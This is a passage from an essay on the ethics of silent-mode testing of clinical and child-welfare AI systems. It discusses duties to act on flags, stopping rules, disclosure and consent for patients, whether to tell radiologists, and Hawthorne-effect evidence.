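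Dare compares how the children fare in the study with how they would fare without it. Tolley's remaining objection rests on a different comparison, with how they could fare if officials used the scores to help them. Vaithianathan made the point from a public official's position, saying that if a tragedy happened during the study, somebody would have to explain to people that "we knew they were high risk at birth".

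The obvious reply is that the people running the trial wouldn't have known whether to trust the model's scores, since the trial's purpose is to find out how good they are. Acting on the first Toronto kidney run, for instance, would have exposed many infants to needless tests. Acting on a false prediction of child abuse can also be cruel. Dare's review warns of stigma and recommends letting families refuse any help the model leads to.

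But certainty isn't necessary for a duty to act. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and *C* the harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

In the test on past records, *p* was 0.31 for the highest-scoring children, so acting on these scores would be worthwhile if the benefit to a child at real risk was more than about 2.2 times the harm to a family flagged by mistake. Offering a nurse's visit that parents could decline might easily meet this condition, but removing a child from home because of a score would fall far short of it.

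The ministry didn't know *B*. A working group of officials had advised against using the model to find newborns, partly because nobody had yet shown that the new local support teams helped children and those teams might not have room for more. The man at the pond knows that wading in will save the child, but officials who send a family to an untested and overcrowded service are much less sure that it will help. Cyphers and colleagues set a similar limit on their duty of easy rescue, which lapses if following up old findings would cost too much or take doctors away from current patients.

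So the reply is fairly strong at the start of a run, though weaker for the New Zealand model than for an untested one. It weakens as results come in, and an organisation that refuses to look at them can't keep using ignorance as an excuse.

### Forty flagged scans

Suppose a hospital runs a cancer-detection program silently on chest scans for six months. In the first month, the program flags 40 scans that radiologists reported as clear. Nobody can tell from the log whether those scans show cancer. Somebody has to look at them again and perhaps call some patients back for another test, so even finding out may require acting on the program's output.

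Suppose the hospital does this, and consider two possible results.

| | 2 of the 40 are missed cancers | 30 of the 40 are missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 75% |
| True share compatible with this result (95% confidence) | About 1% to 17% | About 59% to 87% |
| Patients recalled needlessly for each cancer found, if the hospital recalls everyone flagged | 19 | About 0.3 |
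| Further missed cancers to expect among the flags of the next five months | 10 | 150 |

Whichever result it gets, the hospital has to contact the patients whose cancers it has confirmed. A doctor has checked their diagnosis, so it no longer depends on an unvalidated program. It would be indefensible to leave even two such patients uninformed for the sake of a cleaner experiment.

If only 5% of the flags are right, recalling every flagged patient is worthwhile only if the benefit of finding a cancer early is more than 19 times the harm of a needless recall. Many people would accept that trade-off if the recall meant one more scan, but perhaps not if it meant a biopsy. A second look at 40 images is much less of a burden, and it disturbs no patient unless the radiologist sees something. The hospital therefore has a good reason to keep reviewing the flags even if only 5% are right.

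If 30 of the 40 are missed cancers, five more months of silent testing would probably leave about 150 people with cancers the hospital could have found. The hospital should start reviewing every flag immediately. It should also investigate its radiology department, since missing 30 visible cancers in a month suggests a serious problem with staffing, equipment or training. It would still not know how many cancers both the program and the radiologists had missed, or how radiologists would react to the program's advice, but it could study those questions while following up on the flags.

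Evidence would have accumulated differently in New Zealand than in the hospital, where checking a flag can help the patient it concerns. When the authorities confirm that a child has been maltreated, they already know about her, and it is too late for her score to protect her. The confirmation makes other babies' scores more credible, so any new duty is owed to those babies.

### Designs that break the silence

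Total silence and immediate action aren't the only choices. The main designs trade evidence against safety in different ways.

| Design | Cost in evidence | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full silence to the end | None from intervention | People whom the staff missed may wait until the run is over |
| Interim checks with a stopping rule | An early stop leaves fewer cases and less precise results | People flagged between checks wait for the next one |
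| Delayed human review of urgent flags | Later outcomes of the people who get help no longer show what would have happened | A short delay, and some false alarms that reach patients |
| Anonymised logs | Errors and later outcomes are harder to trace | Nobody can recall a patient |

Full silence is easiest to defend when a run is short, the predicted event isn't serious, or no one could do anything useful about it. A program that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital can probably run this way, but one that looks for missed cancers should not.

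Interim checks come from drug trials, where an independent committee sees the results at set points while the researchers remain blind. The committee can end a trial early if a treatment is clearly harmful or clearly better. The reasons for stopping a silent run are slightly different, because hidden output can't directly harm anyone as a drug can. A committee overseeing a silent run mainly needs to watch for signs that the system is finding people whom the staff have missed.

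The committee should fix its stopping rule beforehand, or a few dramatic cases could end a useful run. In the hospital example, it might decide to stop if at least ten of the first 40 flags prove to be missed cancers. This would happen less than once in 10,000 runs if the true share of missed cancers among flags were 5%, and in about 80% of runs if it were 30%. A lower threshold would catch more of the useful programs, but it would also end more runs on weak evidence.

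Delayed review protects people sooner. The radiologist signs the usual report, and a day or two later a colleague checks any urgent flag and contacts the patient's doctor if necessary. The reviewer will judge more independently if the hospital mixes the flagged scans with unflagged ones and doesn't say which are which. Including unflagged scans also reveals some cancers that the program missed.

Acting on a silent system's output loses less evidence when the system detects something that already exists than when it predicts something that may happen. A tumour is still on the scan after a reviewer finds it, so the log can record that the program detected it and the radiologist missed it. The hospital loses only the chance to learn how long the cancer would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But if social workers help a family because the system predicted abuse, and no abuse follows, nobody can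 tell whether the help worked or the prediction was wrong.

Even then, the loss may be small if intervention is rare. Suppose the New Zealand board had required help for 60 of the 3,000 highest-scoring babies. Nobody would know how those 60 would have fared without it, so the share of high-scoring babies who would have been maltreated without extra help would be uncertain by two percentage points, on top of the usual error from chance. That seems a small loss in exchange for being able to act in the worst cases.

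Other research on children already works like this. Susan Morton, who leads a study that has followed about 7,000 New Zealand children since before birth, told RNZ that her team had a process to make sure services reached families who seemed at risk, and that they had used it. Reviewing logs regularly is also practical. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is a protocol for a trial in which heart patients ask an AI system questions. The system isn't silent, but it can't alert a doctor itself, so researchers read the logs every day and refer patients to the clinical team when necessary.

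Published silent-run plans that state such a rule are hard to find. The New Zealand plan is a partial exception because it named a body that could act and required that body to consult the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. However, the ministry's description gives no threshold for "very high risk" and no time limit for a decision.

The Toronto intensive care plan shows why even a careful design needs a rule. Tonekaboni and colleagues expected their trainees to assess as many as 1,200 children over six months. Watching for children at risk is part of the trainees' normal work, so a trainee who thinks a child is deteriorating before she sees the model's estimate can raise the alarm on her own judgement. But if only the estimate alarms her, she needs to know in advance whom to tell.

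Radiologists have begun to discuss the same problem outside silent runs. In the ACR Bulletin (2023), a group at Emory University agreed that a doctor should review any unexpected finding that an AI makes during a patient's care. They thought this might be impractical when researchers run a program over thousands of old scans. In that case, they thought the decision to review should depend on factors such as the program's accuracy, the age of the scans, the staff available and whether patients are still easy to reach. A silent run falls between these two situations. The program may be unproven, as in research, but the scans are new and the hospital usually knows how to reach the patients, which favours review.

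Anonymised logs, as in the Manchester X-ray run, remove that possibility. Anonymity protects people from leaks, but it can also spare researchers an awkward duty to act. Nelson (2005), in *When anonymity is an ethical cop-out*, criticises two large surveys of Scottish schoolchildren for this. In one survey, 100 pupils from a single neighbourhood answered that adults at home tried to hurt them or each other, and nobody intervened. Researchers on the other survey avoided direct questions about abuse because they would have had to report the answers, which would have ended the children's anonymity.

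Nelson accepts that anonymity had a purpose, since children may not answer truthfully if they expect their answers to be reported to the authorities. She suggests compromises such as helplines and a discreet way to direct distressed pupils to professional help. This defence hardly applies to a silent run on medical images, because a scan shows the same thing whether or not the patient expects to be identified. A hospital can replace names with codes and give the key to someone outside the research team, who uses it only when a reviewer confirms an urgent finding. The key could leak, so the hospital should destroy it once it has checked the last urgent flags and collected the outcomes.

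## Whether the people affected should be told

If a hospital keeps a key linking its logs to patients so that it can call them back, it will have to explain those calls. "A program we are testing flagged your scan" is awkward to say to someone who has never heard of the test. Most people in a silent run will get no such call, and will learn that a system scored them only if the organisation tells them. Telling people is a much smaller step than asking their permission, and many arguments support only one of the two.

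### Four levels of openness

| Level | What the organisation does | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Explains the run to each person and includes only those who agree | Stay out by doing nothing |
| Individual notice with a right to opt out | Tells each person and includes everyone who does not object | Stay out by objecting |
| Public notice | Describes the run on a poster, a website or a public register | Find out, ask questions and complain |
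| No disclosure | Tells nobody outside the project | Nothing |

Some arrangements fall between these levels. A hospital can tell each patient about a run without offering an opt-out, or it can announce the run on its website and let readers object. Timing also matters, because information that arrives after a run can still inform public debate but comes too late for anyone who would have refused. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* evaluated a language model on radiology reports, and the ethics board waived written consent on the condition that patients would receive more information about their participation when appropriate.

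It is harder to say whether the general form that patients sign on arrival counts as consent. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, call this "front-door consent", because patients must accept the form or go without care at that clinic. The forms have become so long that patients rarely read or understand them. A sentence in such a form about research and quality improvement may formally count as consent, but it gives people less notice and less chance to object than a short letter with a telephone number to call.

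Researchers and hospitals can still tell patients about a study that has a waiver of consent. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Data Procurement and Consent*, a chapter of an online textbook on clinical trials, note that some studies with a waiver do notify patients. They encourage researchers to find creative ways to notify patients, and hospitals to be open about how they use data.

### Reasons to tell people

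The most familiar argument for telling people is that they are entitled to the information that matters to their decisions, so an organisation that withholds it takes part of the decision away from them. Under a legal test that Spector-Bagdady and London quote, medical information matters if a reasonable patient would consider it significant when deciding whether to accept a procedure. Information about a silent run would rarely meet that test. The patient gets the same X-ray and the same radiologist's report whether or not a program also scores the image, so knowing about the program gives her little reason to refuse the X-ray.

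But she also has an interest in deciding whether to help with the test. She may not want to help a company improve its product or a hospital replace its radiologists, even if helping does her no harm. To refuse, she has to know about the test in time and be able to stay out of it. This supports individual notice with an opt-out. It supports requiring consent only where so many people would object that the organisation can't treat silence as agreement, which may be true of scoring newborn babies for the risk of abuse.

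Control over personal data provides a more direct argument:

1. People should have a say in new uses of their personal records.
2. A silent run is a new use.
3. People can't have a say in a use they don't know about.
4. Therefore the organisation should tell them about the run.

The second premise is weakest when hospital staff process scans on the hospital's own computers to check its service, and strongest when a supplier receives the scans and keeps them to develop other products. In Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some American patients similarly cared more about consent when third parties might receive their information than when their care team used it for treatment. It therefore seems reasonable for hospitals to give public notice when they process the data internally, offer an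 individual opt-out if a supplier receives identifiable records, and seek consent if the supplier may reuse them for its own purposes.

For *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues ran a Delphi study, surveying 14 experts on AI trials repeatedly to find out where they agreed. The experts considered a program that screens young people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist. Ten of them rated statements in the second round, and at least eight agreed that, for consent purposes, patients should understand that their data are being used for clinical trials and potentially for other ends, such as developing drugs. The panel was not judging a silent run, because the program gave patients a result. But a silent run also uses patients' data, and the statement doesn't depend on whether anyone sees the output.

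An organisation may also lose trust if people discover a run later. In New Zealand, the public learned of the newborn study only after the minister had stopped it, and critics still attacked the government for planning it. Discovery is fairly likely, because staff talk, researchers publish, and a hospital may have to recall someone. However, this argument doesn't apply to a run that would certainly stay secret. A public notice would also be enough to satisfy it, as long as people could reasonably have found the notice, and it is doubtful that they could if it was on a page deep inside a hospital's website.

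However much a hospital discloses about a silent-mode test, staff shouldn't deny that it is running if a patient asks. A receptionist who says the hospital doesn't use AI in patients' care may be strictly correct, but the patient will probably conclude that no AI is processing her scan.

Public scrutiny matters because a silent run often comes shortly before a decision to automate something. The decision will be much harder to reverse once the hospital has signed a contract and moved its radiologists to other work. People can object in time only if they know about the run and its purpose. Individual consent adds little here, because patients who agree to the use of their scans have not told the board whether the town wants a machine to report its X-rays. Future patients, who have no scans in the run, have just as much at stake.

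This argument supports a public notice that states the possible next step, the standard the system must meet and the date results will appear. The Delphi panel strongly agreed that patients need clearer ways to contribute to the evaluation of clinical AI. A notice would not give them one if nobody were available to answer their questions.

### Research ethics at the silent stage

Melissa McCradden placed silent runs within research ethics before she led CANAIRI. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) divides clinical translation into three stages, each with its own ethical justification: exploring existing data, a silent period, and a clinical evaluation with current patients. The organisers of the Manchester X-ray run, by contrast, treated it as a service evaluation.

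Silent testing, like research on old records, changes nobody's care, which weakens the case for consent. But the patients are present, as they are in a clinical evaluation. Researchers who study ten-year-old scans may be unable to find the people scanned, whereas a hospital that runs a program on today's scans can hand each patient a leaflet. A team running a silent test therefore can't simply claim that telling patients is impractical, as it may be in research on past data.

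The journal published several commentaries alongside the framework. According to NIH Collaboratory's *Ethics Core Members Pen Guest Editorial for AJOB Focus on Machine Learning* (2022), critics argued that existing ethical and regulatory solutions don't adequately protect communities at higher risk from biased models. Individual consent would do little to solve this. A patient can withhold her scan, but she can't tell from one scan that a program misses tumours more often in people like her. To see that, her community would need the results for each group, which an organisation can publish whether or not it asked for consent.

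In *Nature Medicine*, Perni, Lehmann and Bitterman (2023) call disclosure a "minimal standard" when patients' data are used in an AI trial that may affect clinical decisions, even if the trial doesn't need written consent. They would require something close to individual notice. AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, a summary from the Harvard programme behind the paper, explains that AI is often "silent" to patients, who may be in a trial without knowing it. This use of "silent" differs from the one in silent-mode testing, because the AI's output may influence the patients' treatment.

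Most of their reasons don't apply to a fully silent run. They worry about how doctors will respond to an AI's advice, how hard that advice may be to interpret, and what the system's data leave out. None of these can affect a patient's care if nobody acts on the output. They also want patients to keep the right to determine how their healthcare decisions are made, and by whom or what, but in a silent run the same doctors make those decisions as before.

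The answer changes if the hospital reviews urgent flags, as it should when the program looks for cancer. Any patient in the run might then get a call because of the output, so the run may affect clinical decisions and falls under the standard that Perni and colleagues propose. The hospital doesn't know in advance whom the program will flag, so it would have to tell everyone at the start. Reviewing urgent flags therefore protects patients better and also strengthens the duty to inform them. It would also make the letter easier to write, because the hospital could say that a specialist will check any urgent finding.

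### Reasons not to require consent

Consent in medical research exists largely so that people can weigh the risks to their health, and a silent run changes no decision about their treatment. Some bioethicists would drop full consent for much low-risk research. Applied Clinical Trials' *Full informed consent questioned certain circumstances* reports a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whose authors argued that current practice often overprotects patients from research that hardly affects what matters to them. This is a good reason to spare patients a long form, but not to hide the run from them, since a poster doesn't burden anyone the way a form does.

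Asking everyone for consent also takes time. If staff in Manchester had spent five minutes on consent for each of the 13,802 X-rays, they would have needed about 1,150 hours, or the full-time work of three or four people for two months. In an emergency department, many patients would be too ill to follow the explanation. Adding a paragraph to an appointment letter would take little time, so these difficulties are a reason to notify patients instead of asking for consent, but they don't justify secrecy.

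Refusals create a more technical problem, because the people who stay out may differ from those who take part. Suppose that a share *r* of the patients with a disease stay out, and that the system detects a share *s* of those who remain. Its sensitivity for all patients must then lie between

(1 − *r*)*s* and (1 − *r*)*s* + *r*

The lower limit is what the sensitivity would be if the system missed every case among the people who stayed out, and the upper limit is what it would be if the system found them all. In a British poll, Censuswide's *The Invisible Algorithm*, 43% of adults said they would opt out of AI in their healthcare if they had the choice. If 43% of the patients with cancer stayed out of a run, and the system's sensitivity was 90% among those who took part, its sensitivity among all patients with cancer could be anywhere from 51% to 94%. If 3% stayed out, the range would be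 87% to 90%.

These limits are extreme. If the system were ten percentage points less sensitive for the people who stayed out, measured sensitivity would be about four points too high with 43% missing and only 0.3 points too high with 3% missing. Missing people would affect the estimates for small groups more. The second kidney run in Toronto included six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls, and losing 43% of them would have left three or four.

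The danger is much greater under a consent rule than under an opt-out, because only a consent rule excludes people who never reply. The hospital can also count opt-outs by age, sex or district, without scoring those people's scans, to see which groups are underrepresented in the sample. The poll was about AI in live care, and people may not act as they tell a pollster they would, so the refusal rate in a real silent run could be far from 43%.

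The objection also depends on the hospital later using the system on the people who refused the test. If those people can also refuse the live system, the test sample should leave them out. If they can't, the hospital is avoiding refusals now to measure a system that nobody will be able to refuse later. That may be justified for a safety alarm that covers a whole ward, but it makes public notice of the plan more important.

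Finally, consent can become a substitute for safeguards. Spector-Bagdady and London argue that patients can't assess whether an AI is accurate or fair, so their agreement can't make a poor system acceptable. They distinguish choices that depend on a patient's own values, such as whether to talk to a mental-health chatbot, from features of the whole clinic, such as a sepsis alarm built into its records. The clinic has to justify those features by their safety, effectiveness and fairness. Likewise, a patient's signature doesn't excuse weak data security in a silent run or the lack of a plan for urgent flags. But a hospital can have good safeguards and still tell people, so this argument doesn't justify secrecy.

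Existing consent forms give some support to this worry. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (2026) examined 114 forms from AI trials in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Of these, 66 (58%) didn't disclose the type of AI or what it was for, and 21 mentioned no risks. Only 16 were both short and readable by the researchers' standard. Only 30% of the registry entries left out the AI method, so a member of the public who looked up one of these trials could sometimes learn more than a participant who signed the form. The final forms that participants saw may have differed from the public versions.

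The forms were also vague about withdrawal. All of them guaranteed the right to withdraw, but 51 didn't explain what would happen to data the researchers already had. Thirty promised to destroy the data, 29 allowed continued use, and four let the participant choose. A silent run with an opt-out needs a rule for existing data too, because a patient may object after the program has scored her scan. Deleting the score would respect her wishes, with little downside if few people ask.

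One compromise is to adjust the level of consent to the case. *Informed consent and ethical considerations in AI for dentistry and medicine*, a literature review, supports matching consent to risk, automation, data use and the effect on clinical decisions, though it found that most work on the subject is still conceptual. A single risk score would hide how these factors differ in a silent run. The run has no effect on decisions, but it may use as much data as a live system, and its purpose may be full automation.

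### The case against any duty to disclose

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, goes further and rejects a general duty to tell patients about medical AI. He asks whether it is wrong for a doctor not to tell them, and leaves open whether telling them would be better. He discusses unchanging systems that advise doctors in live use, and mentions silent testing only as one of the safeguards that should come before it. He replies to four arguments for disclosure, and some of his replies apply better than others to a silent run.

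The first argument for telling patients is that a system may put them at risk, because it may be biased, fail in a new hospital, or be vulnerable to attack with manipulated data. Hatherley thinks the danger from such attacks is exaggerated, and that hospitals should reduce the other risks before using a system instead of asking patients to accept them. He also sees a double standard, because nobody requires doctors to disclose their own biases. Critics answer that doctors may follow a biased machine without noticing. He replies that experts tend to distrust algorithms, but in the heart-sound trial physicians often followed an AI that had stopped working. This dispute hardly matters for a silent run, because a biased score changes nobody's care. The main remaining risk is a leak, which a hospital should prevent whether or not patients know about the test.

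A second argument comes from the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who defend a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They base it on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the concern that AI will take control of important institutions. Hatherley objects that patients could then refuse any practice they had rational concerns about, and that hospitals would need to keep parallel services without AI. But during a silent run the hospital already provides the service without AI, so patients who opt out don't need a parallel one. A very broad right is also easier to accept when using it burdens others so little. Concern about the future is a natural reason to refuse a silent run, which may be a step towards automation.

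The argument from materiality holds that patients must know about an AI if the knowledge would change many of their decisions. Hatherley gives four replies:

1. Doctors don't disclose everything else that influences them, such as a half-remembered lecture.
2. Patients' preferences can't settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might want to know whether their doctor is gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them.
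3. There is no evidence that people who distrust algorithms also distrust doctors who use them.
4. A reasonable patient wouldn't change her decision, because distrust of algorithms is an irrational bias.

The comparison with a lecture is weak for a silent run, because remembering a lecture doesn't send the patient's scan to a supplier. The point about prejudice is sound, and it means that a poll can't create a duty by itself. Evidence on the third reply is mixed. Most patients questioned by Stroud and colleagues said their opinion of a doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, but the 43% in the British poll suggests that many people would at least say no to the AI. The fourth reply, that it is irrational to distrust an algorithm known to do better than people, doesn't work for a silent run, because nobody knows before the test whether the algorithm does better. A patient may also refuse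 because of her views on automation or concerns about her data, however accurate the system is.

The last argument is about autonomy. A system can contain value judgments that the patient doesn't share, such as a preference for length of life over quality of life. Hatherley answers that a doctor can still discuss the options with the patient, and that medical textbooks contain value judgments too. In a silent run, these judgments don't affect the people whose scans are used. But the team may use the results from those scans to choose a cut-off, and so decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each cancer found. If the system later acts alone, no doctor will discuss that choice with each patient, so people can have a say in it only before live use, and they need public notice to do so.

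Hatherley also fears that hospitals and developers would use disclosure to avoid blame, by claiming that patients knew what they were accepting. This is a real danger, especially when patients sign a form. However, secrecy can also protect these organisations, because people cannot question a failed test they have never heard of. A public notice that commits the hospital to publishing its results makes it harder for the hospital to avoid responsibility.

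### What people say they want

Stroud and colleagues asked 42 American patients how important it was for their care team to inform them about "every AI use in your care". Twenty-eight (67%) said it was important or very important, and the other 14 were neutral or said it was unimportant. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 52% to 79% because it was so small. The patients came from a registry of research volunteers, and 34 had at least a bachelor's degree, so they may differ from patients in general.

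In their comments, some wanted to know about AI that played a critical part in their care, such as diagnosis, but not about AI that scheduled appointments, a distinction the question had not made. They disagreed about consent for analyzing their data. One almost expected the analysis to happen without permission, others thought a single broad consent was enough, and some wanted to be asked every time.

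Larger surveys have found strong support for notice. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* cites an American national survey in which more than 80% of people thought they should be notified whenever AI is used in their healthcare. In the British poll, 84% wanted providers to tell patients about AI in diagnosis or treatment, and 62% of that group, or about 52% of all adults, wanted this in every case. The British figures deserve some caution because Censuswide, a polling company, presents them as advice to healthcare brands.

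Clinicians have been less enthusiastic about telling patients. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence in Real-World Health*, held three focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Patient advocates and ethicists tended to favour telling patients, while physicians feared that it would overwhelm patients and add to their own work. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. But only two of the 19 were patient advocates, far too few to establish that patients and doctors generally differ.

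Physicians in Houston also worried about opt-outs. One didn't see how to switch off some of the models, and wondered whether a patient who objected would have to go without care. Some participants therefore proposed telling patients about AI without letting them refuse. A silent run doesn't need that compromise, because the patient's care doesn't depend on the system. The team only has to filter out her record before scoring.

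Patients and physicians in Belgium were both divided over whether patients should be told about the use of AI. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a hospital in Liège, then interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians. Twelve of the 51 didn't know whether AI had played a part in their own diagnosis. One patient compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools were no concern of his, and said "he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. Some physicians saw telling patients as part of respecting their autonomy, while others feared it would cause confusion or needless anxiety about false alarms.

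All these questions were about AI that helps with care. No published study seems to ask people about a system whose output nobody will use, and not all the reasons people gave would apply to one. The Belgian patient wanted to know about influence on his doctor, but a silent run would have none. The physicians' fear of false alarms wouldn't apply if no patient saw them. Concern about who receives the data would still apply.

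The closest study may be *Perspectives of youths on the ethical use of artificial intelligence in health*. Researchers interviewed 28 people under 18 at a children's hospital, asking separately about research on health data, clinical trials of AI, and AI in ordinary care. The young people were generally positive about AI and wanted to be involved in research on it. But in the trials they discussed, the AI could affect care, and a silent run falls between those trials and research on data.

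A hospital could fill much of this gap by asking its own patients, as the Toronto kidney team did when it questioned 44 families about AI in care. It would need to describe the silent test plainly and ask whether people would want a letter, a poster or nothing. It should then ask whether their answer would change if the supplier kept the images, or if the aim was for the AI to report X-rays without a radiologist.

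## Whether the people making the decisions should be told

Radiologists at a hospital running a silent test may have more at stake than its patients, because the test records the radiologists' mistakes and its results could determine whether they keep the work. But there is a scientific argument for keeping the test secret from them, since knowing about it could change how they read scans. This argument doesn't apply to patients, whose knowledge of the test can't change a scan.

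1. People work differently when they know that somebody is comparing them with a machine.
2. The change is large and lasting enough to distort the comparison.
3. The comparison is useful only if it shows how people usually work.
4. An accurate comparison matters more than these people's interest in knowing about it.
5. Therefore the organisation should not tell them.

The first premise is plausible. A radiologist who knows about the run might look at each X-ray for longer, or recommend more follow-up scans for fear of missing something the software finds. She would probably find more tumours and raise more false alarms, and the log would record more cautious decisions than she usually makes.

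### How much people change when somebody watches them

Researchers call this change the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago that hosted experiments on workers' productivity between 1924 and 1933. Studies of hand-washing have found some of the largest effects. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,047 matched pairs of open and secret observations at a hospital in Taiwan. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of occasions when they knew they were being observed and 55% when they didn't.

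The effect also reversed the ranking of nurses and doctors. Nurses did much better than doctors under open observation (84% against 68%), but doctors were slightly ahead under secret observation (57% against 54%). Designers of silent runs worry about this kind of distortion. Some of the gap may come from the observers, since most of the open ones were nurses and most of the secret ones were medical students.

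Hand-washing is unusually easy to improve at will, whereas a radiologist can try harder but can't simply decide to see a tumour. A silent run also has no observer in the room, which seems to matter. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, an electronic system in a Brazilian intensive care unit recorded hand-cleaning on 51% and 71% of occasions in two periods with a human observer present, but 40% when it ran around the clock without one.

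Studies of medical judgement are more relevant. In *An Observational Study of Antibiotic Prescribing Behavior and the Hawthorne Effect*, Mangione-Smith, Elliott and colleagues (2002) looked at children with coughs and colds. Doctors prescribed antibiotics for viral infections 29 percentage points less often during a study with questionnaires and audio recording than in visits outside it. However, the two figures came from different kinds of record and partly from different winters.

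Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, found that the quality of care given by clinicians in Tanzania rose by 13 percentage points when the research team arrived, then fell as the clinicians saw more patients. Clinicians returned to their usual level after 10 to 15 observed visits, according to a World Bank blog post by Gokul and a co-author.

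*Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews* (Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues, 2016), another Tanzanian study, is the closest match to an announced silent run. On two days a week, an interviewer outside the clinic questioned patients as they left. The clinicians had consented to the research, and the interviewer told them about each visit. The researchers compared the clinics' own records of 19,579 consultations on days with and without interviews. On interview days, the odds that a clinician recorded a malaria test were 11% higher, and the odds of prescribing malaria drugs without a test result were 27% lower, but chance could explain either difference. The comparison may understate the effect of being monitored, because the clinicians knew that researchers would photograph their records for the other days too.

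Reviews of the whole field also suggest that the effect is often small. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, combined 15 studies and found that taking part in research multiplied the odds of the measured behaviour by 1.41 on average. In the eight better studies the figure was 1.04, which could be due to chance. If a clinician usually makes the right choice in 80% of cases, an odds ratio of 1.41 would raise this to about 85%, and one of 1.04 to less than 81%. The average is only a rough guide because it covers behaviours as different as drinking alcohol and blinking. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found significant effects in 12 of 19 studies, but none in three controlled studies of health professionals.

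Some effects last longer. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) describes an 18-month trial in which clinicians who received no intervention still cut their rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescribing by 11 percentage points. The Hawthorne effect could explain this, but so could a general trend towards fewer prescriptions.

The evidence therefore only weakly supports the second premise for long tests in which software collects the data. But nobody seems to have measured how doctors' behavior changes when they compete with a machine, and fear of losing their jobs may be a stronger motive than any in these studies.

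### Two hospitals

A hospital can tell its radiologists about the silent run and still prevent them from copying the AI's output by withholding it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used the same arrangement for half of its simulated patients. The physicians knew about the AI but didn't see the suggestions it generated in those cases. The judges who scored the diagnoses didn't know whether the physician had seen a suggestion.

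The remaining danger is that people will take extra care. Imagine two hospitals that each test the same X-ray program for six months. Ashby tells its radiologists about the test, and Brookfield tells nobody. At each hospital, 50 X-rays a month show a tumour. The radiologists usually find 40 of these, and the program finds 43. Suppose learning about the test makes Ashby's radiologists more careful for a month, and they find 44 tumours that month.

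Over six months, Ashby's radiologists find 244 of 300 tumours (81%) and the program finds 258 (86%). The true gap is six percentage points, but Ashby measures less than five. It can correct this by leaving out the first month, because over the other five months its radiologists find 200 of 250 tumours (80%).

Brookfield gets the right answer immediately if the run stays secret. If a technician mentions it in the fourth month, its radiologists become more careful too, and they also end with 244. But the managers don't know this, so they don't know which month to leave out. Such secrets often leak. Hospital staff interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* described nurses who recognised hand-washing auditors and warned their colleagues. Even student auditors stayed unnoticed for only about a month. A silent program is harder to spot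 than a student auditor, but radiologists work closely with the people who install such programs.

Ashby can also check its assumption that the extra care lasted a month, because it has reports from before the announcement, when nobody had any reason to behave differently. If the radiologists' recall rate or reading time jumped after the announcement and then returned to its old level, the effect has probably passed.

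If the effect lasted all six months, the radiologists would find 264 tumours and beat the program. Ashby might then reject software that would have done better than its radiologists usually do. This is a real drawback, but wrongly keeping the existing service is safer than wrongly removing the radiologist. Ashby would also have learned that its radiologists can find 88% of tumours, and it could ask what they were doing differently. If they were simply recalling more patients, their specificity would have fallen.

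Telling people can also improve the evidence, because they can then be asked about the model's results. In Toronto, Kwong and colleagues used discussions among several professions to work out why their model had failed. Brookfield can't ask its radiologists why they disagreed with the program, because they don't know it exists.

### Telling people part of the truth

A hospital that still worries about extra care can hold back some details of the run without hiding it altogether.

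| What the hospital tells its radiologists | Effect on the evidence | What the radiologists lose |
|---|---|---|
| A run will take place this year, but not when | Extra care spreads over the year, so there is probably less of it in any month | They can't tell when somebody is scoring them |
| The dates, but not which cases the hospital will score | Nobody can take special care over the scored cases, but scoring a fifth of the cases takes five times as long | Very little |
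| Nothing until the run is over | The baseline is clean if the secret holds, but staff will suspect later runs | They can't object or ask questions in time |

General notice without dates is the best of these options for a short test, because a one-month test can't leave out its first month. It would work better if the hospital and its radiologists agreed on the plan beforehand, including the test's purpose and the rules for using the results. Not telling radiologists which cases were chosen improves the evidence less, since a radiologist who is nervous about the test may read every X-ray more carefully.

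Telling the radiologists after a silent run is honest, but it comes too late for them to influence the run. Waiting is easiest to defend when the run is short, the log contains no names, and somebody outside the project has agreed that telling them in advance would spoil the results. Few silent runs seem likely to need this delay, given how much Ashby can learn from its old reports.

### The error record

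A silent run can produce a list of each radiologist's mistakes, but that list is much less reliable than the total for the department. Suppose 20 radiologists each see ten tumours, and each has a true sensitivity of 80%. The chance that a particular radiologist misses four or more is about 12%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 92%. The hospital would very likely find someone who appeared to miss at least 40% of tumours, even though all 20 were equally good.

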